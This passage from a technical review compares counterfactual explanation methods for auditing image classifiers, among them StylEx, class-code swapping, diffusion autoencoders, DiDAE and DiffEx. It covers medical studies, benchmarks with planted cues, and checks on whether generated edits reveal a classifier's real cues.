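However, the method has a serious drawback for audits because it moves the whole latent code in a single direction. Like progressive exaggeration, it therefore has a single control for all cues.

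Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, tested whether the videos help detect the classifier's errors. One has the same initials as a co-author. The classifier had predicted one of six findings for each of 240 X-rays, and half of its predictions were wrong. The radiologists rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5, once with three gradient heatmaps and once with the video and its heatmap.

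With the video, readers' confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in wrong predictions should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant (p = 0.57). Both averages are small compared with the standard deviation of the individual differences, which was about 1. So the videos made readers slightly more confident when the classifier was right and did not help them notice when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues say the result raises concerns about overconfidence.

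For pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, one radiologist suspected that the classifier sometimes responded to the chest tube that doctors insert to drain the air. The heatmaps fit this suspicion, because they hardly overlapped with the areas that experts had outlined. Digitally erasing the tube and running the classifier again would test it.

### When the generator cannot draw the cue

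The retinal generator that drew only healthy eyes is the clearest case of a missing cue. Cohen and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they varied the size of their autoencoder's latent code. The autoencoder lost small features such as the ribs when the code was too small. Large codes improved the reconstructions, but the edits became spotty and no longer seemed to change the disease. They chose a code of 4,608 numbers and warn that the autoencoder may represent other findings less well, because they tuned it for the ones they studied.

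StylEx's loss on the classifier's output makes such omissions less likely, but it can't rule out that one cue has replaced another.

One can check a particular cue by running the classifier on real photographs with and without it, and on their reconstructions. For ink, one could use pictures of the same moles with and without ink, such as those of Winkler and colleagues. If ink raises the logit by 3 in the photographs but only by 0.3 in the reconstructions, the reconstructions have lost nine tenths of its effect, and AttFind would probably rank ink far too low or miss it.

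To find cues that nobody has thought of, one can sort the photographs by how much reconstruction changes the classifier's logit and look at the fifty pairs with the largest changes. If many of the originals contain hairs that are missing from the reconstructions, the generator is failing to reproduce hairs, and the classifier may be using them as a cue. This takes two classifier runs per image and no searching.

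### When correlated features change together

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that ACE, the method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, added dark patches to some women's chins when it changed their faces from young to old. The paper attributes the patches to the link between beards and age among the men in the data, and treats them as a defect.

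The dark patches on the chin may be a defect, but an age classifier trained on the same men could have learned to associate a dark chin with older age. The patches would then correctly show the classifier's flawed cue, and a method that suppressed them would hide the classifier's fault.

The way a generator is trained can strengthen such changes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) studies "attribute amplification", in which pushing a generator to make one requested change also exaggerates attributes that should stay the same. It reports that Xia and colleagues saw this in 2024 in generators fine-tuned with a predictor, and finds it in diffusion models too. StylEx training probably encourages this less, because it trains the generator to preserve the classifier's output rather than change it. The 2025 paper's remedy is to weight the attributes that should change separately from those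 that should not. This requires a list of attributes, which an auditor looking for unknown cues does not have.

A user can test a suspicious change by applying only part of the edit. For the women's faces, the user would copy the altered chin into the unaltered reconstruction and run the classifier, then repeat the test with the original chin in the altered face. Suppose the full edit raises the logit for "old" by 2.0. If the altered chin alone raises it by 1.5, the classifier uses the patches on it, but if the increase is only 0.1, the patches are mostly the generator's habit.

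This works for changes in different places, provided the seams do not affect the score. It fails for a mole's colour and texture because they occupy the same pixels. For these, one would have to darken the mole with ordinary photo-editing software, or find real photographs that differ in colour but not in texture.

### When the change is too faint to see

Cohen and colleagues describe their method as the opposite of an adversarial attack. An attack can change pixels freely, while their decoder can produce only images that resemble X-rays. They got spotty edits with a large latent code, which suggests that this constraint weakens as the decoder becomes more flexible. A StylEx generator is very flexible and also receives the classifier's gradient during training.

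The worst case is a coordinate that makes a visible change and an invisible one together. Suppose it whitens the hair and also adds a pattern too weak to see, and the age classifier responds only to the pattern. Workers in the user studies would recognise the white hair every time. AttFind would measure a large effect, and the coordinate would flip many decisions and so pass the sufficiency test. People would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses hair colour.

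An easy check is to blur the reconstruction and the edited image by the same small amount and measure the change in the logit again. If the change was 2.0 before the blur and is 1.9 afterwards, a faint fine-grained pattern is not the cause. If it drops to 0.2, the white hair is not the cause. Shrinking and then enlarging both images, or saving them as compressed files, serves the same purpose.

Blurring can also remove a real cue, because some signs of disease are fine textures. It helps to blur some real photographs first and confirm that the classifier still scores them much as before. Another test is to change the hair colour directly in the photograph, without the generator.

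### When the reconstruction already differs from the photograph

Cohen and colleagues measured how much reconstruction by the X-ray autoencoder, without any edit, changes the classifier's output. They used 1,000 images for each of 14 combinations of classifier and finding, half labelled with the finding and half without it. Reconstruction lowered the output by an average of 0.12 for X-rays with the finding and 0.04 for those without it.

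The largest drop was for pleural effusion with the JF Healthcare classifier, whose average output fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The outputs are scaled so that 0.5 is the threshold for a positive decision, so reconstruction moved the average from positive to negative before the explanation began. Avoiding such drops is the main argument for including the classifier in training, as StylEx does.

A difference between a photograph and its reconstruction can make an edit look more effective than it is. If the reconstruction of an inked mole lacks the ink, making the mole paler may change the classifier's decision to benign. If the same edit were made to the photograph, the ink may be enough to keep the decision at melanoma.

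One can test this by transferring the edit to the photograph. Let s be the style vector of photograph x, δ the change to one coordinate and G(s) the reconstruction. The image to classify is

x + G(s + δ) − G(s)

Adding only what the edit changed to the original photograph keeps every detail that reconstruction lost. If the edit moves the logit about as much in the photograph as it did in the reconstruction, the finding holds for the photograph. The addition can leave ghostly outlines where the reconstruction and the photograph are misaligned, so someone needs to inspect the resulting image as well as score it with the classifier.

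### Benchmarks with known cues

Planting a known cue can test the whole procedure at once, as DISSECT did with surgical markings. Recent benchmarks use the same idea. On several datasets where the correct cue is known, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* compares its own method, SCE, with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, but not with StylEx.

One dataset has a copyright tag inserted at a known position, so the researchers can check whether an edit changes it. In another, the label depends on the brightness of a square, but the brightness of the background is correlated with it. The background covers more pixels, and the classifier learns to use the background instead of the square. A third dataset consists of tissue images in which the diagnosis is correlated with the hospital. To find out which of the two a counterfactual has changed, the researchers train an "oracle",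 a second classifier that learns to predict both diagnosis and hospital from data in which they are not correlated. The oracle is also a black box and could make its own mistakes on generated images.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses the squares and the tissue images again, along with CelebA faces in which blond hair is correlated with gender. The misleading feature predicts the label in 98% of the training images for squares and faces, and in all of the tissue images, so a classifier can fit the tissue training labels equally well using the tumour or the hospital. The test set has 1,000 images, balanced so that the misleading feature no longer helps predict the label.

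The same paper plants a cue to check its ranking of visual features. The researchers train a classifier to separate fireboats from lifeboats, using images selected so that jets of water predict the class. They note that finding the jets again is a check on the ranking, not a discovery. The check is also easier than a real audit, because they select the images using the same entry in the method's feature dictionary that the ranking should then find. The test therefore doesn't show what happens to a cue that has no entry.

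A planted cue can also affect the explanation for a condition it wasn't meant for. For *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with cardiomegaly. The text showed up clearly in the explanation for cardiomegaly and faintly in the one for edema, though they had not planted it for edema. They attribute this to the two conditions occurring together. A benchmark that accepted the tag only for cardiomegaly would have counted the edema finding as an error, although the model does seem to have used the tag for both.

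Attri-Net avoids the problem of two black boxes by building the counterfactual generator into the classifier. In a comparison from the same project, *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023), Attri-Net's explanations scored substantially better than those of Gifsplanation, which did about as well as the heatmap method SHAP. But Attri-Net can explain only its own predictions, so a hospital can't use it to audit a classifier it already has.

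*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) distinguishes "true" counterfactual explanations from "false" ones, in which the altered feature does not cause the real label. The term "false" can mislead, because such an explanation may accurately describe a classifier that has learned a shortcut.

### From a coordinate to a medical hypothesis

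With real medical images, nobody knows in advance what a coordinate means, so people have to decide. Lang and colleagues developed a procedure for this in their StylEx study of medical images, published in *eBioMedicine* in April 2024. They train a classifier, train a StylEx generator with it, select the most influential coordinates, and show these to a panel of experts from several fields.

The study covers eight tasks. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. HbA1c measures blood sugar over recent months.

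| Images | Task | AUC | Coordinates that passed the filter | Coordinates the panel reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Outer eye | HbA1c of at least 9% | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
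| Chest X-ray | Black or another race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

Lang and colleagues say they chose classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, to be sure there was something to explain. Four of the eight classifiers fall short of this, two of them by a wide margin.

The filter differs from AttFind. The team started with 5,952 style coordinates and discarded the 2,048 in the first two layers, which often made coarse and unrealistic changes. It moved each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.15. A coordinate passed if this happened in about 10% of the images of both classes or 20% of one, and if its effect had a consistent direction. The team adjusted the percentage by hand for each classifier.

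If a coordinate's values were normally distributed, a shift of four standard deviations from the average would reach a value that only about one image in 32,000 exceeds. Some coordinates may therefore have passed because of images unlike any real photograph.

The panel had time to review only 15 of the 42 coordinates that passed. A specialist in each field chose them, partly by whether the change was easy to see and looked physiologically plausible. That is a sensible way to find signs of disease, but it may miss the classifier's faults, because a change that makes no medical sense may be a shortcut the classifier uses.

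### How the panel worked

The X-ray panel had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two specialists in social factors and health, an expert on how people use computers, and a scientist with experience across medical fields. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists took the radiologist's place. Six of the study's authors took part, so the panel was not independent.

For each coordinate, the members saw five animated images and the changes in the classifier's output. The clinicians first described what changed. The social scientists then added comments, and everyone read all the notes and searched the literature before a joint discussion. Lang and colleagues list four possible verdicts: a known association, an association known in the literature that could use more statistical study, a new association, and a probable confounder or other bias.

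Several coordinates showed known signs. For cataract, one added the spoke-shaped clouding typical of one form of the disease. For smoking, one widened the retinal veins, and for abnormal X-rays, one enlarged the left side of the heart. The team calls these positive controls because they confirm that the procedure can find signs doctors already know.

The spokes are weaker evidence against the two-black-boxes objection, because a generator trained on photographs of cataracts may learn to draw them together with whatever the classifier uses. A negative control would be more informative, such as a classifier trained on images with the lens covered. If StylEx still ranked spokes highly for that classifier, they would reflect the generator's habits.

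### Eyeliner, dark X-rays and collarbones

One coordinate thickened the eyeliner and raised the classifier's score for low haemoglobin. The classifier also predicted sex, and the eyeliner raised its score for "female" too. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel concluded that makeup was probably a proxy for sex.

Another coordinate darkened the chest X-ray and raised the score for "abnormal". The panel suspected that this effect reflected the use of portable machines at the bedside, where patients are sicker and exposure varies more. The study describes the change inconsistently. Its results section calls the darker images overexposed, which is what darkness usually means in radiography, but its abstract links underexposure to abnormality.

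A thicker corneal arcus (a pale ring at the edge of the cornea) lowered the classifier's HbA1c score. The clinicians had expected the opposite, because both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. Researchers who knew the data thought the likely reason was that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. Plots of HbA1c and diabetic eye disease against age supported this explanation.

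The classifier's score for "Black" fell when the collarbones sat higher relative to the lungs. High collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays, which made up 68.9% of the images of Black patients in this collection and 75.9% of those of white patients, so the direction of the effect fits the data. The panel had expected bedside X-rays to be more common among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often. The difference between the groups is small and can explain very little of the classifier's AUC of 0.961, since guessing between them from the type of X-ray alone would give an AUC of about 0.54.

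### What a possible new sign still needs

The study's most interesting candidate for a new medical sign is a paler eyelid edge, which raised the classifier's score for high HbA1c. The panel linked it to disease of the eyelid's oil (meibomian) glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. The panel also listed other explanations, including medication, irritants, hygiene and makeup. The HbA1c classifier is the weakest of the eight, with an AUC of 0.702.

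Lang and colleagues stress that their method generates hypotheses and does not establish causes. Changing the coordinate did cause the classifier's output to change, but it is an inference that the pale eyelid was responsible and not something else in the edited image. Concluding that people with high blood sugar have paler eyelids takes a second inference, about patients rather than the classifier. Claims about the classifier are easy to confuse with claims about patients. For example, Google wrote in its summary of the study that thicker eyeliner correlated with lower haemoglobin levels, although StylEx had only shown an effect on the predicted level.

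To test whether the classifier uses a pale eyelid edge, one could lighten the edge in real photographs and see whether the score rises. To test whether the pale edge is a sign of diabetes, clinicians who do not know the patients' HbA1c values could grade the eyelids in photographs from another clinic, and a statistician could check whether the grades predict HbA1c after accounting for age, sex and makeup. If only the first test succeeded, the pale edge would be a decision cue but not a sign of diabetes.

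Lang and colleagues report that the experts could not form a hypothesis about some coordinates. They could see that something in the animation changed but could not clearly describe it or explain why it might matter.

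## Replacing StyleGAN with class codes, diffusion models or attributes named in text

StylEx coordinates have no names, so people have to work out what each one changes. StylEx also needs a new generator for every classifier, which took about a week of training on eight GPUs for the original models. Later methods reduce one or both of these problems by replacing the StyleGAN2 generator. Some use a network that separates class features from everything else, some use a diffusion model, and one uses an image editor that follows written instructions.

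### Swapping class codes between images

In *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) split each image's latent code into two parts. The class code has eight numbers and should contain everything that bears on the class. The individual code has 256 × 64 × 64 numbers, about a million, and should contain the rest, such as the shape of the skull in a brain scan. Giving a healthy scan the class code of a scan with a tumour should add a tumour without changing the skull.

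The individual code has more than five times as many numbers as a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, so it could easily store the tumour too. To prevent this, training swaps class codes between pairs of images. For a healthy scan A and a scan B with a tumour, one step runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes a class code and an individual code for each scan.
2. The decoder combines A's individual code with B's class code, and B's individual code with A's class code.
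3. A discriminator scores how real the two new images look and whether each belongs to its new class.
4. The encoder processes the new images, the program swaps the class codes back, and the decoder should return the original scans.

If B's individual code still encoded the tumour, combining it with A's class code would produce an image with signs of both classes. The discriminator would probably reject this image as unrealistic or as belonging to the wrong class. Over many pairs, this penalty removes class features from the individual code, and the reconstruction losses push them into the class code.

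The classifier can label the training images, and it can also replace the part of the discriminator that judges the class. In the training losses that Xie and colleagues published, however, the discriminator learns to judge the class from labelled real images. The class code can then pick up anything that separates the classes, including features that the classifier ignores.

Swapping class codes led the classifier under study to assign the intended class to between 88.8% (brain scans) and 98.5% (faces sorted by gender) of the test images in each of five collections. For ICAM-reg, an earlier method with a similar code, the range was 15.7% to 82.2%. Training took 2.6 to 18.7 hours, compared with 20.0 to 49.5 hours for StylEx on the same collections.

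The method explains a decision by moving an image's class code in a straight line towards a code from another class, generating images along the way and comparing them. It moves all eight numbers in the code together, so it has no equivalent of a StylEx coordinate, and it does not rank anything. If a melanoma's class code contained both dark colour and ink, transferring it to a benign mole would add both. An auditor could try class codes from melanomas with and without ink, but would first have to suspect that ink mattered.

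Xie and colleagues also report better heatmaps than StylEx on all five collections. They covered the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's probability fell. On faces, it fell by an average of 0.293 for their method and 0.089 for StylEx. StylEx was meant to show what the cue is, but this comparison tests only how well each method locates it.

### What diffusion models reconstruct

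A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that the training program adds to real images in many small steps. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder to a diffusion model, and the encoder's latent code guides the removal of noise. The autoencoder redraws a photograph from this code, which the user can edit, and a noise image, which stays fixed. In *DiffExplainer*, Fang, Wu and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder to explain a classifier that predicts from lung CT scans whether a patient will die within a year. The autoencoder's reconstructions were almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.99 out of 1. Two GAN-based autoencoders, one of them built on StyleGAN, failed to reproduce the airways and blood vessels.

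The comparison favours the diffusion model because the noise image can store details missing from the latent code. This also makes reconstruction a weaker check on what the latent code covers. If a StylEx reconstruction lacks ink, the auditor knows that the generator may have no coordinate for it. A diffusion autoencoder can restore the ink from the noise even if no change to the latent code can add or remove it.

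Fang and colleagues trained the autoencoder without the classifier, so the same autoencoder can be used with several classifiers. They then trained a small linear network to predict the classifier's output from the latent code, and moved the code in the direction that changed this prediction most. The small network agreed with the classifier on 96% of test cases. But the method gives only one direction, which changes all the cues together.

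### Several directions in a diffusion model

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) is the closest diffusion counterpart of StylEx. The method of Kazimi and colleagues, described below, has the same name but works differently. As in StylEx, the latent code includes the classifier's output, and training adds a KL loss on this output to the usual noise-prediction error.

A second stage then learns a chosen number of directions in the latent space. Its main loss is contrastive, so it is lower when edits along the same direction are alike and edits along different directions differ. The search that follows works much like AttFind but measures effects on the classifier's probability instead of its logit.

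The contrastive loss compares features computed from the latent codes, not from the images, so two directions can differ in the latent space and still change the image in the same way. This happened with images of cells treated with nocodazole, a drug that scatters a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus. Every direction the method found showed the same scattering. Bourou and colleagues suggest this was because the images had too few colour channels, but scattering may also have been the drug's only visible effect. In another collection of images, showing cells treated with a different drug, the three strongest directions differed. One removed nearly all the cells, one removed the material around the nuclei but kept several nuclei, and one moved the nuclei closer together.

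On faces, the strongest direction towards "male" in the generator trained with the classifier mainly shortened the hair. The best direction from Sobieski and Biecek's method changed several attributes at once, but shifted the classifier's output more. Their method found no explanation for the cell images. It searches using a single image and its generator is trained without the classifier, so the comparison does not show which of these differences explains the results.

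Other diffusion methods separate features without studying an existing classifier. Jain and colleagues, who cluster latent codes by class label, tested whether they could separate "attractive" and "eyeglasses" after merging the two labels. They report that 87% and 75% of the altered images matched the intended attribute, compared with 65% and 59% for DISSECT. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer whose numbers stand for named concepts, which a user can switch on or off while the model generates an image. Like Attri-Net, the model can explain only its own predictions.

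### Ranking a ready-made dictionary by flipped decisions

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026) avoids training a generator for each classifier. Its method, DiDAE, encodes images with a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. A diffusion model learns to turn these codes back into images. A separate dictionary lists directions in the space of codes, and each direction is used like a StylEx coordinate. For everyday photographs, the researchers used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions.

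To edit an image, DiDAE changes the amount of one direction v_k in the code z from c_k to c′_k:

z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k

Each edit sets the amount to the highest or lowest found in a set of real images, so it stays within the range that occurs in the data. The published StylEx code for chest X-rays can go far beyond that range.

DiDAE uses the classifier only after all this training. It fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the dictionary amounts, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and uses the formula to choose which edits to draw. Suppose the formula gives a mole a score of −2, where a positive score means melanoma, and each unit of an "ink" direction adds 0.8. Flipping the prediction then takes 2.5 units. If the mole has no ink to start with, DiDAE draws the edit when the highest amount in real images is 3 but skips it when the highest is 2.

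DiDAE then runs the real classifier on the edited image and encodes the image again. An edit counts as a verified flip only if the class has changed and the new code has moved the right way along the intended direction. DiDAE ranks directions by their number of verified flips.

In the test with fireboats and lifeboats, where the researchers had planted jets of water as a cue, the linear formula predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, and 92 of them passed this check. The formula alone would have ranked a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" second, with 309 predicted flips, but only 4 of those passed.

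For a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars and was trained on ordinary photographs, the top direction was "bin", followed by "tracks" and "graffiti". The automatic names described the edits poorly. "Bin" changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate cue, and "tracks" produced a view down the rails, often with no car in it. These "tracks" edits often redrew the whole scene, so a verified flip in the classifier's decision does not prove that the rails caused it.

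Retraining the classifier gives some evidence that does not depend on generated test images. The first author marked the directions he considered spurious, and the researchers added images altered along those directions to the training set with their original labels. On real photographs, the classifier's average accuracy across groups with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The corresponding average for the planted water jets rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. The evidence for tracks is weak because the original classifier misclassified only 2 of the 45 test photographs with tracks.

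The paper overstates a limit of earlier gradient-free methods, including Sobieski and Biecek's, when it says they give only one direction per classifier. Sobieski and Biecek report several directions, including some they added to make the explanations more diverse.

### Searching through attributes named in text

Kazimi and colleagues take candidate attributes from text instead of a latent space. They give a few sample photographs to GPT-4, which accepts images and text, and ask it for attributes that an image editor could change. GPT-4 returns a hierarchy, such as "face features", then "beard", then "goatee". An editing program, Ledits++, uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL to apply each attribute to the sample photographs. Neither GPT-4 nor Stable Diffusion XL needs training for a new classifier.

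The classifier enters only when DiffEx scores these edits. The score of an attribute s is the classifier's average output after the edit:

f(s) = (1/N) · Σ C(g(x_i, s))

Here g(x_i, s) is photograph x_i with attribute s applied, and N is the number of photographs. Trying every combination of attributes would take too long, so DiffEx uses a beam search:

1. Score the broad groups at the top of the hierarchy.
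2. Keep the best B groups whose score reaches a threshold.
3. Add more specific attributes from the next level to each of these.
4. Keep an addition only if it scores higher than the candidate it extends.
5. Continue down the hierarchy and return the best combination.

The printed algorithm never replaces the candidates from step 2 with the better ones from step 4, so a literal implementation could repeat the same level forever, though the text makes clear that the search should move down.

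DiffEx's search can miss a strong cue if the cue's group scores low. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a general request for "accessories" gives an average score of 0.28 for "old". DiffEx then never tries "glasses", even if glasses alone would give 0.7.

DiffEx has the advantage over AttFind of also examining combinations of attributes. In one example, changing lip colour or eye makeup alone barely affected an age classifier, but changing both raised its score for "young" considerably. The beam search would still miss such a pair if neither attribute passed the first threshold. In a test with a cat-and-dog classifier, adding a collar strongly raised the score for "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suspect that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs.

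Kazimi and colleagues report in their supplement that their method took 16.7 minutes to edit and rank 200 attributes, compared with 30.3 minutes for StylEx. They also added 100 edited faces to the training data of classifiers for age and gender. The age classifier's accuracy on people with bangs rose from 68% to 96%, and the gender classifier's accuracy on people with makeup rose from 91% to 95%. They did not compare this with adding 100 real photographs of such people, which might have worked equally well.

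### The two DiffEx user studies

Fifty people gave the edits an average of about 3.2 out of 5 for avoiding unrelated changes. For showing the intended change, the averages were 3.39 for birds and 3.66 for faces. Kazimi and colleagues conclude that the edits minimised unrelated changes, which is generous given that 3.2 is close to the middle of the scale.

The bird recognition test with 35 people also included Grad-CAM, a heatmap method. The table shows what people saw in each condition in addition to the original and edited photographs.

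| Method | Additional information | Correct answers, average | Range over eight attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap over the edited photograph | 53% | 35–76% |
| StylEx | None | 76.5% | 65–91% |
| DiffEx | Name of the attribute | 88.4% | 82–97% |

DiffEx's lead over StylEx is doubtful for the reasons given earlier, and the Grad-CAM result is also hard to interpret. A heatmap shows where the classifier found evidence, not what an editor changed. In the sample question, the edit changed the beak's shape, and the heatmap covered the beak and the wing. If the classifier relied on the wing, the heatmap was right, but anyone who therefore answered "feather texture" was marked wrong. People did worse with the heatmap than with the edited photograph alone, perhaps because the question asked which feature the last image highlighted.

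Neither study tested whether people understood the classifier any better, and neither included the retinal images or the leaves.

### Named and unnamed cues

The methods differ most in what a new classifier requires.

| Method | What one edit changes | Basis of the ranking | Work for a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| StylEx | One style coordinate | Average effect on the logit | Train a new generator and search it |
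| Xie and colleagues | The whole class code | No ranking | Train again if the classifier takes part in training |
| Bourou and colleagues | One learned direction | Average effect on the probability | Train a new diffusion model and directions |
| *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* | One dictionary direction, or a pair | Verified flips | Fit a linear formula |
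| Kazimi and colleagues | One or more named attributes | Average output after the edit | Run the search again |

The last two save the most work, but only where a suitable dictionary or editor already exists. For tissue images, DiDAE required training a dictionary and adapting a diffusion model. General image editors also can't make some edits; Ledits++ failed to add a mole, a nose ring or large earlobes to a face. A failed edit leaves the classifier's output almost unchanged, so DiffEx would give the attribute a low score even if the classifier relied on it. Someone has to look at the edited images before concluding that a cue does not matter.

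An attribute's name may also not specify what the editor changed. The highest-scoring attribute for retinal images was "glaucoma", with an average change of 0.43 in the classifier's score. Glaucoma is a diagnosis, and the editor may draw several signs of it at once. An auditor who knows that "glaucoma" raises a disease score still doesn't know which of these signs the classifier uses. Here too, the generator's biases can be mixed up with the classifier's cues, because Stable Diffusion XL learned what each word looks like from its own training images.

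Kazimi and colleagues list up to ten attributes per subject for DiffEx, while StylEx's published lists have three to eight. They interpret this as broader coverage, but the two teams explained different classifiers. DiffEx's face and leaf classifiers also used CLIP, so the cues they rely on may be unusually easy to put into words.

The bigger loss is that DiffEx tests only the cues on its list. The medical StylEx study by Lang and colleagues found a link between eyeliner and predicted low haemoglobin, which DiffEx could have tested because GPT-4's list for faces includes eyeliner. The study also found a cue in chest X-rays, the height of the collarbones relative to the lungs. That cue is much less likely to be listed, and an editor might not be able to change it. StylEx can find such a cue without anyone naming or suspecting it first, provided its generator has learned to draw it. DiDAE doesn't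 require a name for the cue either, but its dictionary must contain a direction for it.
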